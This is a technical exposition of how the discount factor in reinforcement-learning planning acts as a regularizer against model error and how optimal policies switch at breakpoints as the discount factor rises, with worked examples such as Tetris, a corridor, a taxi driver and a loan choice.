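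The planning loss was a U-shaped function of the guidance factor γ, so planners with very short or very long horizons did worse than those in between. With more data, the loss fell and the best γ rose. Averaged over all MDPs, the best γ was roughly 0.4 with 5 trajectories and 0.65 with 50. The best γ was also positively correlated with the amount of data in almost every individual MDP, although the correlation was often weak.

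A related experiment compared each policy's value in the estimated model with its value in the true MDP. As γ rose, the value in the estimated model kept improving, but the value in the true MDP improved and then declined. This pattern is typical of overfitting, and it is more direct evidence for that explanation than the bound is.

A guidance factor of 0.65 corresponds to an effective horizon of about three steps, while the evaluation horizon is 100. Such a short horizon probably works in these random MDPs because a single action can lead from any state to half of all the states, so the effects of a choice soon fade. *On shallow planning under partial observability* found that in similar MDPs with an exact model, the average loss from a short horizon was only about 4 percent, even at γ = 0. When the loss is that small, a small reduction in model error is enough to outweigh it. In the corridor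 from the first section, by contrast, a planner with γ below 0.97 never walks to the right end, even with a perfect model, so a three-step horizon would be a bad choice there even when the data is noisy.

The gains were also fairly small. The plotted losses go up to about 5, and policies in these MDPs have values of roughly 70 to 82, so choosing γ well made a difference of a few percent.

Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shape in the same kind of MDP, and noted that it appears far more reliably in experiments than in the bound. Khetarpal and colleagues separated the accuracy of the model from the amount of data in the current task. Their planner faced 15 similar tasks in a row, with five samples per state-action pair in each, and used what it had learned in earlier tasks to improve its estimates. The best guidance factor rose from below 0.5 in the early tasks to above 0.7 in the later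 ones. So a better model allows a longer horizon even if the improvement comes from prior knowledge rather than more data in the current task.

### The same pattern in tree search

A planner can have an exact simulator and still work with an inaccurate model. UCT, the tree-search algorithm from the previous section, estimates the value of each action from a limited number of simulated trajectories starting at the current state. With few trajectories, the deeper parts of the tree contain very little data.

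Jiang and colleagues tested this on RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot has to find valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor. They varied the search depth instead of γ and measured the total reward per episode. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 trajectories per decision, the best depth was always an intermediate one, and it increased with the number of trajectories. They only tried depths up to 20 steps, while episodes usually lasted hundreds. Searching to the end of an episode would have taken too much computation, but even at the depths they could compute, searching deeper didn't always give more reward.

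Systems that plan with neural-network models face a similar problem. *HaM-World* (2026), which learns to control simulated robots, plans only six steps ahead. The paper explains that the model bases each prediction on the state it predicted before, so small errors compound until different states look the same. *VIGOR* (2026) uses three steps, which it describes as standard practice for planners of its kind. In tests with 3, 5 and 10 steps on two tasks, longer horizons slowed learning, but final performance was similar.

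*HaM-World* searches six steps ahead and adds an estimate of the remaining value, so later rewards still count. A shallow search like this relies less on long chains of predictions, but unlike a lower γ, it doesn't reduce the weight of distant rewards.

### Choosing γ by cross-validation

The best guidance factor depends on the true MDP, which the planner doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, a common way to set regularizers in supervised learning. The procedure has four steps:

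1. Split the observed transitions at random into k equal parts.
2. Set one part aside, estimate a model from the rest, and plan in that model with each candidate γ.
3. Estimate a second model from the part set aside, and use it to evaluate each of the resulting policies with γeval.
4. Repeat this for every part and choose the γ with the highest average value.

In tests on 10,000 random MDPs with k = 3, this method came close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size. No single fixed value did so. For example, 0.3 performed much worse than the best γ when data were plentiful, as did 0.99 when data were scarce.

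However, cross-validation is less trustworthy for planning than for supervised learning. Held-out examples normally give an unbiased estimate of a model's error, but the value of a policy isn't a simple average over transitions. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in a state where it stays with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves permanently to a state with no reward. At γeval = 0.99, the first state's true value is 1.98. With two sampled transitions, the estimated probability of staying is 0, 0.5 or 1, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives estimated values of 1, 1.98 and 100. The probability estimates are right on average, but the average estimated value is about 26. An error like this can lead to the wrong policy being chosen, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a myopic policy may look good in a model estimated from a small held-out set.

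The problem becomes harder when there are too many states to count transitions. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers agents that learn only from recorded data. It criticizes existing methods for choosing these agents' settings by testing every candidate policy in the real environment, which is often impossible. In its large experiments, policies could be ranked reliably from recorded data alone, but only with careful choices of learning algorithm and value estimation method. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still describes tuning from data as a long-standing problem. Methods that estimate a policy's value from recorded data either become extremely noisy over long horizons or have settings of their own that must be chosen.

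### Tetris, where the model is exact

A lower discount factor can also help when the model has no errors. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, studied Tetris, a video game in which the player arranges falling pieces to complete and remove lines. Its rules are fully known, and a line counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the evaluation factor is 1. Their program removed an average of about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88. The best earlier results for this type of method were around 6,000. Lowering γ thus gave a fivefold improvement, compared with a few percent in the random MDPs.

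Here the error comes from how the program stores values. Tetris has too many board positions to list, so the program uses approximate value iteration, which describes each position by a few features and calculates its value from them. No setting of the feature weights gives the right value for every position. Each round of value iteration adds a new approximation error, which carries into the next round.

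Petrik and Scherrer bound the loss by a sum of two terms. The cost of short-sightedness is the same (H − h)R as before. For the approximation error, they start from a standard bound and assume that each round's error is at most a fraction ε of the largest possible total reward, which gives

2εγh³R

This grows even faster with the horizon than Jiang and colleagues' model-error term. For an evaluation factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the combined bound is lowest at a guidance factor just under 0.8.

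They then argue that this doesn't fully explain the improvement. In any given MDP, the values of two policies can't differ by more than a constant times h, so the true approximation loss can't keep growing like h³. Bounds that do can overstate the error a thousandfold when γ is close to 1. If the approximation loss grows only in proportion to h, as the loss from short-sightedness does, a lower γ may not help at all.

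Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. The board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four, so a player can complete at most one line per 2.5 pieces on average, but approximation errors arise at every step. Lowering γ therefore removes more error than reward. This explanation avoids the exaggerated bound, but its prediction is still weak. In their example with an evaluation factor of 0.99, it predicts an improvement only if the approximation error is at least 40 percent of what an agent would collect from a full reward at every step.

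Sparse rewards don't always favour a low γ, though. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 was vital for good performance on AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. A likely reason for the difference is that a good Tetris player removes another line every few pieces, so even a short horizon contains some rewards, while a short horizon in a large maze may contain none to guide the agent.

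Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer with first showing that a short horizon can reduce the loss from an inaccurate model, and present their own work as the counterpart for errors due to scarce data. The two kinds of error have different remedies. More data will improve noisy transition estimates, and the best guidance factor will then rise toward the evaluation factor. In Tetris, simulating more moves doesn't make the program's features any more expressive, so the best γ can stay well below 1 however much it plays. Raising it would take better features or a different way of representing values.

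A shorter horizon can also help when the agent lacks information about the current state. *On shallow planning under partial observability* trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With accurate sensors, 0.98 worked best. With moderate noise added to the sensor readings, some agents with shorter horizons did better. With very strong noise, no discount factor helped, because the agents could no longer tell what the pole was doing.

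## Is lowering the discount factor the best guard against a bad model?

Lowering γ is the easiest way to protect a planner from a bad model, because it requires changing only one number in an existing program. But a lower γ gives less weight to everything the agent expects to happen later, including what the model predicts correctly. Several alternatives limit only the parts of a plan that depend on unreliable estimates, and the evidence so far mostly favours them when data are uneven or when good plans take many steps.

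### A penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a lower γ does in temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the values of states directly from recorded transitions. Suppose the agent was in state s, received a reward r and moved to state s′. The algorithm changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error

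r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Multiplying this error by γeval/γ and rearranging gives

[ (γeval/γ) r + γeval V(s′) − V(s) ] − ((γeval−γ)/γ) V(s)

The part in brackets is the usual TD error for the evaluation discount factor γeval, with a larger reward. The last term pulls V(s) toward zero, exactly as a penalty of λV(s)² would, where λ = (γeval−γ)/(2γ). So TD learning with a lower γ produces the same estimates at every step as TD learning with γeval, scaled-up rewards, a smaller learning rate and a penalty on squared values. For γeval = 0.99, λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5.

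The penalty can be severe. A state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever has a value of 100 at γeval = 0.99, but the penalized estimate for γ = 0.9 converges to 10. The penalty does no harm if the estimates still rank the actions correctly, and it can help when a few lucky transitions have inflated some estimates.

L2, a more common regularizer, penalizes the squares of the program's parameters. If the program stores one number per state, the parameters are the values, and the two penalties have the same form when the data cover all states equally. In a neural network, the parameters are connection weights, so the penalties differ.

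Amit and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 random problems, each set in a 4×4 grid. When data were scarce, both reduced the error in the estimated values, and by similar amounts. Combining them could improve the agent's policy considerably. They also varied two properties of the data:

- **Coverage.** Both methods helped more when the data covered the states evenly. The theory had predicted this for a lower γ, because its penalty depends on how often the data visit each state. But L2 showed the same pattern, so the penalty's dependence on visits probably isn't the whole explanation.
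- **Mixing time.** Both methods helped more when the process was slow to forget its starting state, because two short trajectories then say little about the other states.

These properties affected how much regularization helped, but not which method was better. The result on mixing is also less encouraging than it looks. When mixing is slow, a short horizon misses most of an action's consequences, so a lower γ could lead the agent to choose worse actions. The test didn't check for this, because it only measured how well the agent estimated the values of a fixed policy.

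Amit and colleagues also trained neural networks to control simulated robots, using at most 200,000 steps of experience, and judged them by undiscounted total reward. The best γ was around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with less data. L2 regularization with γ fixed at 0.999 did better than lowering γ on some robots and worse on others. Amit and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

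### Imaginary observations

In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) proved that planning in an estimated model with a lower γ gives the same policy as planning with γeval in an altered model. In the altered model, each action has its estimated effect with probability 1−ε, where ε = (γeval−γ)/γeval. Otherwise, it sends the agent to a random state, drawn from the same distribution whatever the current state and action.

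The proof takes a few lines. In the altered model, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γeval(1−ε) × (average best value after the estimated effect) + γeval ε × (average best value after a random jump)

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it acts as a constant added to every reward and doesn't change which policy is best. Dropping it leaves ordinary planning with a discount factor of γeval(1−ε), which is γ.

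For γeval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, ε is 1/11, so the planner acts as if one action in eleven failed and moved the agent to a random state. This resembles the random termination from the first section, except that the agent continues instead of stopping.

The equivalence also explains how a lower γ protects against noise. Lowering γ multiplies the estimated difference between any two actions' effects by γ/γeval, which shrinks it. In the most misleading sample from the machine with states X and Y, B leads back to X both times and A never does. The estimated difference is then 100 percentage points, although the true difference is zero. Planning with γ = 0.4 is like planning with 0.99 after cutting this difference to 40 points, which is still enough to make the planner choose B. When γ is below 0.28, the remaining difference is too small to affect the choice.

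Statisticians often handle scarce data in a similar way, by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. The imaginary observations represent a prior, meaning what one would assume before seeing any data. If a planner adds m of them to n real observations of a state-action pair, the prior gets a weight of m/(m+n). Normally m is fixed, so the prior matters less as data accumulate. A lower γ gives the prior the same weight ε for every pair, which implies

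m = n × (γeval−γ)/γ

The number of imaginary observations therefore grows in proportion to the number of real ones. For γeval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the planner adds one for every ten:

| Real observations of a pair | Imaginary observations implied by γ = 0.9 | Weight of the prior | Weight with 5 imaginary observations for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 4.8% |
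| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 0.5% |

Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularization where there are more data. It may be clearer to say that the weight stays constant when it should fall as the data increase. One weight can suit every pair if they all have about the same number of observations. But if some have ten and others a thousand, any γ low enough to protect the planner from errors in the poorly known pairs also makes it rely too little on the estimates for the well-known ones.

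Suppose the agent in the corridor from the first section has tried every move 1,000 times. With five imaginary observations per move, the planner allows for a 0.5 percent chance of a random jump at each step. It expects to finish the 100-step walk without a jump about 61 percent of the time, so it still walks to the right end. With γ = 0.9, it acts as if the chance of finishing without a jump were about 1 in 14,000, and it stays at the left end. It would stay there even with a million observations per move.

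The implied prior is also the same for every state and action, so it contains no information about where an action is likely to lead. This suits problems where the agent can reach almost any state in one step, but in a corridor or a building most moves lead somewhere nearby. A designer who knows this can write a better prior by hand.

Rathnam and colleagues propose setting the weight separately for each state-action pair, so as to minimize the expected squared error of its estimated transition probabilities. For a prior under which all N states are equally likely, the best weight is

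ε* = K/(K+n), where K = Σ p(1−p) / Σ (1/N − p)²

and the sums run over the probabilities p of moving to each state. K is zero if the action always leads to the same state, so the prior gets no weight. If there are ten states and the action leads to five of them with equal probability, K is 8. The prior then gets half the weight after eight observations and 7 percent after a hundred.

A planner doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to use its estimates in the formula. In their experiments, this still worked better than using one weight for all pairs. Even a uniform prior with a fixed number of imaginary observations outperformed a lower γ across the environments they tested, including the kind of random MDP that Jiang and colleagues had used to show the benefit of a lower γ.

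However, better probability estimates don't guarantee a better policy. In River Swim, a test problem where the agent must swim right to reach a large reward, overestimating the chance of moving right still leads to the best policy, but a smaller underestimate may not. Model-free versions of the method did worse than a single weight for all pairs.

The correction also can't be a separate discount factor for each pair, because the jump term would then differ between actions and could no longer be dropped, as the proof requires.

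In offline learning, where the agent has only recorded data, a common alternative to lowering γ is pessimism. A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from the value of actions that the data cover poorly. This keeps an action from looking best just because it worked well in its only recorded trial. A lower γ doesn't do this, because it discounts the future equally after well-tested and poorly tested actions. The method from Rathnam and colleagues does depend on the amount of data, but it pulls estimates toward an average, which can raise them as well as lower them. It therefore lacks the performance guarantees of some pessimistic methods, though Rathnam and colleagues consider it more practical for small datasets.

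### Planning for random slips

Arumugam and colleagues tested another regularizer on the same random MDPs. Their planner looks for the best policy assuming that the agent will carry out its chosen action with probability 1−ε and otherwise pick an action at random. This makes plans that rely on a precise sequence of moves less attractive, so the planner has less opportunity to exploit errors in the model.

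As with γ, intermediate values of ε gave the lowest loss, but the best ε fell as the amount of data grew, while the best γ rose. The two methods also have nearly the same worst-case loss when the model is exact. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γeval = 0.99, an agent that slips one time in eleven loses at most 90.9, compared with at most 90 for planning with γ = 0.9. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that planning for slips may be another way to shorten the horizon, because random actions make later states harder to predict.

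The similarity probably depends on the random MDPs, where one action can lead to half of all states. In the corridor, the two methods give opposite plans. If a slip means moving left, moving right or staying put at random, it sets the agent back about one step. With ε = 1/11, the walk takes about 110 steps on average, and a reward at the end keeps about a third of its weight at γeval = 0.99. The planner still walks to the right end, while a planner with γ = 0.9 stays where it is. Slips only move the agent to places it could have reached anyway, so they preserve the layout of the problem.

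A designer can also restrict the policies directly. In a simulated moon landing, Arumugam and colleagues trained neural-network policies of different sizes inside a learned model. Performance in the model kept improving with network size, but performance in the actual environment declined beyond about 250 hidden units. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that future methods should regularize unevenly, allowing more complex plans where the model is accurate.

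### Trusting the model only where it is accurate

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method of this kind, which changes how many steps the agent simulates with its model and keeps γ the same. To estimate the value of a state, the agent simulates h steps and adds a learned estimate of the value from there on. The agent relies more on the model when h is larger, and doesn't use it at all when h = 0.

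The agent learns how far it can trust the model in each state, as follows:

1. For each recorded transition, it measures the distance between the model's prediction and the state that actually followed.
2. It treats this distance as if it were a reward, and uses TD learning to predict the total error over the next h steps from any state.
3. It averages the value estimates for all h up to a maximum, giving less weight to those with a larger predicted error.

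Xiao and colleagues tested an agent that adapts how many steps it simulates with its model. In a maze of four rooms, the model was accurate in three rooms and made random predictions in the fourth. The agent learned to simulate several steps in the accurate rooms and almost none in the fourth. It learned faster than an agent without a model, while an agent that always simulated five steps failed to learn. With a perfect model, the adaptive and fixed methods performed equally well. The adaptive method also did better in mazes where the agent had learned its model in an open space, so it could predict free movement but not collisions with walls.

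The advantage disappeared when the agent had to learn its model during the task, probably because the model kept changing and its errors were hard to track. The advantage returned when the agent trained the model only on the half of the data with the smallest predicted errors. The model was then accurate in some places, and the agent could detect where to ignore it.

These experiments used only five runs per setting and didn't test a lower γ, so they don't show how much better the adaptive method is than lowering γ. But the method has a clear advantage in principle, because an unreliable model in one room doesn't reduce the weight the agent gives to a goal in another.

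### Sharing data between tasks

A better model also allows a longer horizon, as in Khetarpal and colleagues' work on a series of similar tasks. Their method combines observations from the current task with the average model from earlier tasks. It gives the earlier tasks less weight when the current task supplies more data or when the tasks differ more from each other. Unlike a lower γ, this prior contains information about each state-action pair and loses influence as new evidence arrives.

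The benefit depends on how similar the tasks are. When Khetarpal and colleagues made the tasks differ more, the average of earlier tasks predicted the next one poorly. The loss then barely fell from task to task, and the best γ stayed near 0.5. But using the earlier data didn't make the plans worse overall.

They also tried two rules for raising γ automatically as data accumulated. Both did better than planning with the evaluation factor of 0.99 throughout. The better rule, which they derived from their bound on the planning loss, also beat the best fixed γ chosen in hindsight and did nearly as well as choosing the best γ for each task separately. But the rule needs a starting value, and they based their recommended range on the values that had worked best in their own experiments, which a planner facing an unfamiliar problem would not have.

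### Missing information about the current state

*On shallow planning under partial observability* argues that short horizons do less harm when the agent can't tell exactly which state it is in. The argument uses the two quantities from the bound on short-sightedness. If several states look the same to the agent, each observation stands for an average over them. Averages differ less than the states themselves, so the agent's actions have a smaller effect on what it observes next (action variation), and the difference in value between situations usually shrinks too (value-function variation).

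The paper tested this on 10,000 random MDPs with ten states, merging the states into eight, six, four, two or one observation. With fewer observations, planning with a low γ lost a smaller share of the achievable value. The discount factor above which the best policy stopped changing also tended to fall. With only one observation, γ = 0 was enough, because the agent always saw the same thing and could only pick the action with the best average reward. But at high γ, merging states sometimes increased the variation in value, because the best policy for the merged states did badly in the real ones.

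But the agents in this test could not reduce their ignorance, because they had no memory and responded only to the current observation. An agent that has memory and can give up immediate reward for a closer look will do so only if it gives future rewards enough weight.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, studied such agents. In a simulated diagnosis, the agent has to identify which of four conditions is present. It can run either of two tests, each 80 percent accurate and costing 1, as often as it likes. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50. The planners were the same two as in the bandit task from the first section, and both had a correct model. The results were as follows:

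| γ | Tests, reward only | Correct, reward only | Tests, with information credit | Correct, with information credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 88.0% | 5.8 | 86.4% |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 88.2% | 6.1 | 89.2% |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 90.2% | 9.9 | 97.2% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 89.6% | 9.7 | 97.4% |

At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the credit for information made almost no difference. At 0.99, it led the agent to run about four more tests and make far fewer mistakes. The bandit task showed the same sudden change. The paper's main text describes performance as robust to the choice of γ, but its appendix contradicts this.

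Cooper and Velasquez explain the result by saying that heavy discounting cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations needed. This doesn't quite fit the numbers, because the effective horizon is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and the agents never averaged more than about ten observations. The agents also searched only two or three steps ahead in these tasks. A more likely explanation is that each observation delays the final reward, and heavier discounting makes the delayed reward worth less. In the bandit task, the best option gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1, so an agent that is 60 percent sure expects about 6.4 from choosing now. Waiting one step lowers that by 0.64 at γ = 0.9, 0.32 at 0.95 and 0.06 at 0.99, in addition to the 0.5 penalty for looking. The credit for one look is at most 0.19, so it outweighs the loss from waiting at 0.99 but not at 0.95, which matches the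 sudden change.

Not every task that requires several observations shows this effect. In a third task, the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger and can gather information only by listening. Both planners succeeded at least 99 percent of the time at every γ. At γ = 0.9, the reward-only planner listened 2.8 times on average instead of about four and earned slightly more reward as a result. The penalty for opening the wrong door is 100, so the agent has a strong reason to listen even if it discounts heavily. Lowering γ is more dangerous when each observation has a small or uncertain benefit but several together lead to a much better decision.

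### When is a short horizon worth using?

Lowering γ works best as a quick remedy when data are scarce everywhere, the effects of actions fade within a few steps, and the agent can undo its mistakes. The random MDPs in which it has done well have most of these features. Rathnam and colleagues note that a low or zero discount factor is common in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly when data are scarce. This may be reasonable for a phone app that chooses when to send reminders, if one reminder has little effect on the user's response to the next. It is harder to justify for a treatment whose benefits appear months later, or for a test that is worth running only because it improves a later decision.

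Lowering the discount factor does the most damage when a good plan requires many steps with no reward along the way. Compared with planning at γeval, planning at a lower γ multiplies the weight of a reward k steps away by (γ/γeval)^k. For γ = 0.9 and γeval = 0.99, the reward keeps 75 percent of its weight after three steps, 39 percent after ten and less than 0.01 percent after a hundred. This reduction depends only on the delay, so it applies even when the route to the reward is perfectly reliable.

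A designer who is unsure can plan with both discount factors and check where the two policies disagree. In the machine with states X and Y, a disagreement over B may be based on just two samples of each action, which is a good reason to prefer the short-horizon policy. In the corridor, planning with 0.9 and 0.99 gives different actions in the 36 leftmost positions. If the agent has tried each of those actions a thousand times, model error is no reason to prefer the short-horizon policy, and the designer should keep γ at 0.99.

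## How does the best policy change as the discount factor rises?

Comparing the best policies at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 shows which actions differ, but the best policy may also change and change back between those values. In the corridor it changes only once, near γ = 0.970. In other problems it changes at several values of γ, and raising γ past one of them can move the agent away from the best long-term policy.

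### A finite number of breakpoints

*Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (Smallwood, 1966) considers decision-makers who don't know their discount factor γ precisely. It gives a procedure for finding the γ at which two policies are equally good, and extends it to divide any range of discount factors into regions, each with its own optimal policy. A finite MDP with fixed rewards and transition probabilities has a finite number of regions.

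Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, worked out all the regions for a textbook problem about a taxi driver. The driver serves three areas and has two ways of finding passengers in each. One way always pays more at once, while the other makes it more likely that the driver's next trip starts in area 2, where fares are highest. At γ = 0 the driver takes the higher immediate pay everywhere. As γ rises, the driver changes method in one area at a time:

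- in area 2 at γ ≈ 0.14, accepting 15 instead of 16
- in area 3 at γ ≈ 0.52, accepting 4 instead of 7
- in area 1 at γ ≈ 0.79, accepting 2.75 instead of 8

Here a higher γ always makes the driver more willing to give up pay now for a better position later. Only four of the eight possible policies are ever optimal.

The number of breakpoints is finite because, under a fixed policy, the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Each value equals the state's immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. For n states this gives n linear equations, and solving them produces these ratios. For example, the machine that alternates between rewards of 1 and 0 has a value of 1/(1−γ²) in the rewarding state.

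The values of two policies in a given state are equal only where a certain polynomial in γ is zero. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this polynomial has degree 2n−1 and always has a root at γ = 1. Unless the two values are equal at every γ, they can therefore cross at most 2n−2 times below 1. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so there are finitely many crossings in total, and the best policy can change only at a crossing.

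*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a general limit on how many different sets of optimal policies can occur as γ varies. For 10 states and 2 actions, the limit is about 110 million.

Some problems have no breakpoints. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) proves that if all states have the same optimal value at even one γ, the optimal policies are the same at every γ. The agent then has no better state to aim for, so it has no reason to sacrifice immediate reward. But such problems are probably rare. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that in the vast majority of deterministic environments, some choice of rewards makes the best action depend on γ.

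These results hold the transition probabilities fixed, so a policy can be optimal at one γ and not at a higher one. They are consistent with Jiang and colleagues' theorem that raising γ never removes an available policy, because the theorem lets the probabilities vary.

The argument also relies on the planner maximizing an expected sum of rewards in a known MDP. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain why the argument fails for a planner that cares about risk. The best action in a state may then depend on how many steps have passed, so there are infinitely many policies to compare. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, study planners that prepare for the worst case within a set of possible transition probabilities. For some unusual sets, the values oscillate so much as γ approaches 1 that no single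 policy stays optimal. They also show that virtually all sets used in practice don't have this problem, as long as the uncertainty about each action is separate from the rest.

### A choice that reverses twice

Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which the agent makes a single choice among three actions. It can be read as a choice among three offers of money:

- **Cash** pays 1 immediately, so its value is 1 at every γ.
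- **Loan** pays 6 after one step and takes back 8 after two, so its value is 6γ − 8γ².
- **Deposit** pays 8/3 after one step and takes back 16/9 after two, so its value is (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

| γ | Cash | Loan | Deposit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | Cash |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | Cash or loan |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | Loan |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | Cash or loan |
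| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cash or deposit |
| 0.99 | 1 | −1.90 | 0.90 | Cash |

Below γ = 1/4, the agent takes the cash because it gives too little weight to the 6 that the loan pays a step later. Between 1/4 and 1/2, it takes the loan because it gives enough weight to the 6 but too little to the repayment. Above 1/2, it gives the repayment enough weight to choose the cash again. An agent with γ = 0.1 therefore makes the same choice as one with γ = 0.99, but the agent with γ = 0.1 would take the cash even if the loan never had to be repaid. If its γ is raised to 0.4, it gives later rewards more weight but takes the loan, which is the worse choice when judged with γ = 0.99.

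The deposit is optimal only at γ = 3/4, where it ties with cash. A planner would rarely use exactly this value, but when γ is between 0.7 and 0.8, the values of the deposit and the cash differ by at most half a percent, so a small error in the estimated values is enough to make the agent choose the deposit.

### Any pattern of reversals

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove in Theorem 3.7 that the best choice can reverse any even number of times as the discount factor rises, at any chosen values. For any odd number N and any N−1 breakpoints between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with N+1 states and two actions in which two policies alternate as the only optimal one, switching at each breakpoint.

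The proof constructs such an MDP. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. The other leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, so its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. For any N chosen breakpoints, the rewards can be set so that this polynomial has degree N, equals 1 at every breakpoint and equals 0.9 at γ = 0. A polynomial of degree N can equal 1 at most N times, counting multiplicity, so it must pass from one side of 1 to the other at each breakpoint.

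For breakpoints at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards in the chain are about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The agent takes the single reward below 0.2, the chain from 0.2 to 0.4, the single reward from 0.4 to 0.6, the chain from 0.6 to 0.8, and the single reward again above 0.8. A designer who tests 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 sees the agent take the single reward each time and might conclude that γ doesn't matter in that range, but at 0.7 the agent takes the chain. Since the theorem allows breakpoints anywhere, no fixed list of test values is fine enough for every problem.

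The order of the rewards limits how many times the better of two policies can change as γ rises. Let d₀, d₁, d₂, … be the differences between their expected rewards at each step, from a given starting state. The difference in value is d₀ + d₁γ + d₂γ² + …, and by Descartes' rule of signs it has at most as many positive roots as the sequence has sign changes. In the corridor, the walker gets less than the stayer for 100 steps and more from then on, so the sign changes once and there is at most one breakpoint. Comparing the loan with cash gives −1, +6 and −8, which allows two breakpoints, and comparing the chain with the single reward allows four.

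As the discount factor rises, a plan with early losses and permanent later gains can overtake its alternative only once. A plan that also has late losses can overtake its alternative and then fall behind again, so designers should be more careful with it. A mine, for example, costs money to open, earns a profit for some years and then needs an expensive clean-up. A very short-sighted planner may reject it because of the opening cost, a moderately short-sighted one may accept it, and a far-sighted one may reject it because of the clean-up.

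The method from Hordijk and colleagues finds every breakpoint instead of testing a few values of γ. It starts with the best policy at γ = 0, finds the next γ at which a different action in some state becomes better, makes that change, and continues until γ reaches 1. At each stage it only needs to compare the current policy with those that differ from it in one state, because a policy that no such change can improve is optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions in each, that means 10 comparisons per stage instead of 1,023.

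But the calculations involve polynomials instead of numbers. For a car-replacement problem with 40 states, Hordijk and colleagues describe a table with 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40, and say only that a computer could presumably handle it. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available implementation.

### What does a switch cost?

At a breakpoint, the two policies are equally good by definition, so choosing either one costs nothing if γ is also the evaluation factor. Feinberg and He's results limit the cost nearby. They prove that raising the discount factor from α to β changes the optimal value of any state by at most

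(β−α)/(1−β) × the largest optimal value at α

(taking absolute values if some are negative). If no reward is negative, this also bounds the loss from planning with α when the evaluation factor is β. It replaces the largest conceivable value in the earlier bound for an exact model with the largest value the agent can achieve at α.

The bound depends on the gap between the two discount factors relative to 1−β. Raising the factor from 0.80 to 0.81 can cause a loss of at most 5 percent of the largest value at 0.80. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99, also a gap of 0.01, can cause a loss of up to 100 percent.

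When the evaluation factor is far above the breakpoint, the cost can be large or small. In an example from Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, a robot repeatedly chooses between two errands. Going to the printer takes 5 steps and earns 5 at the end, an average of 1 per step. Fetching the mail takes 10 steps and earns 20, an average of 2 per step. (The paper's text gives the mail reward as 10, but its averages and its breakpoint both require 20.) If the robot always runs the same errand, the two values are

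printer: 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)  mail: 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰)

Since 1−γ¹⁰ = (1−γ⁵)(1+γ⁵), the mail is better exactly when 4γ⁵ > 1+γ⁵, or γ > 3^(−1/5) ≈ 0.803. Schneckenreither uses this result to correct the breakpoint of 0.75 given in an earlier paper.

A robot that plans with γ = 0.80 goes to the printer. If we evaluate that policy at γ = 0.81, it is worth about 3 percent less than fetching the mail. At γ = 0.99, the printer policy is worth 98 and the mail policy 191, so the loss is 49 percent.

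The taxi driver's last breakpoint, 0.79, is almost the same as the robot's, but the cost of missing it is much lower. The following values are for a driver who starts in area 1, with an evaluation factor of 0.99:

| Planning with γ | Areas where the driver gives up immediate pay | Value at 0.99 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | None | 919 | 30% |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | 2 | 1,238 | 6% |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | 2 and 3 | 1,302 | 1.6% |
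| Above 0.79 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1,323 | 0 |

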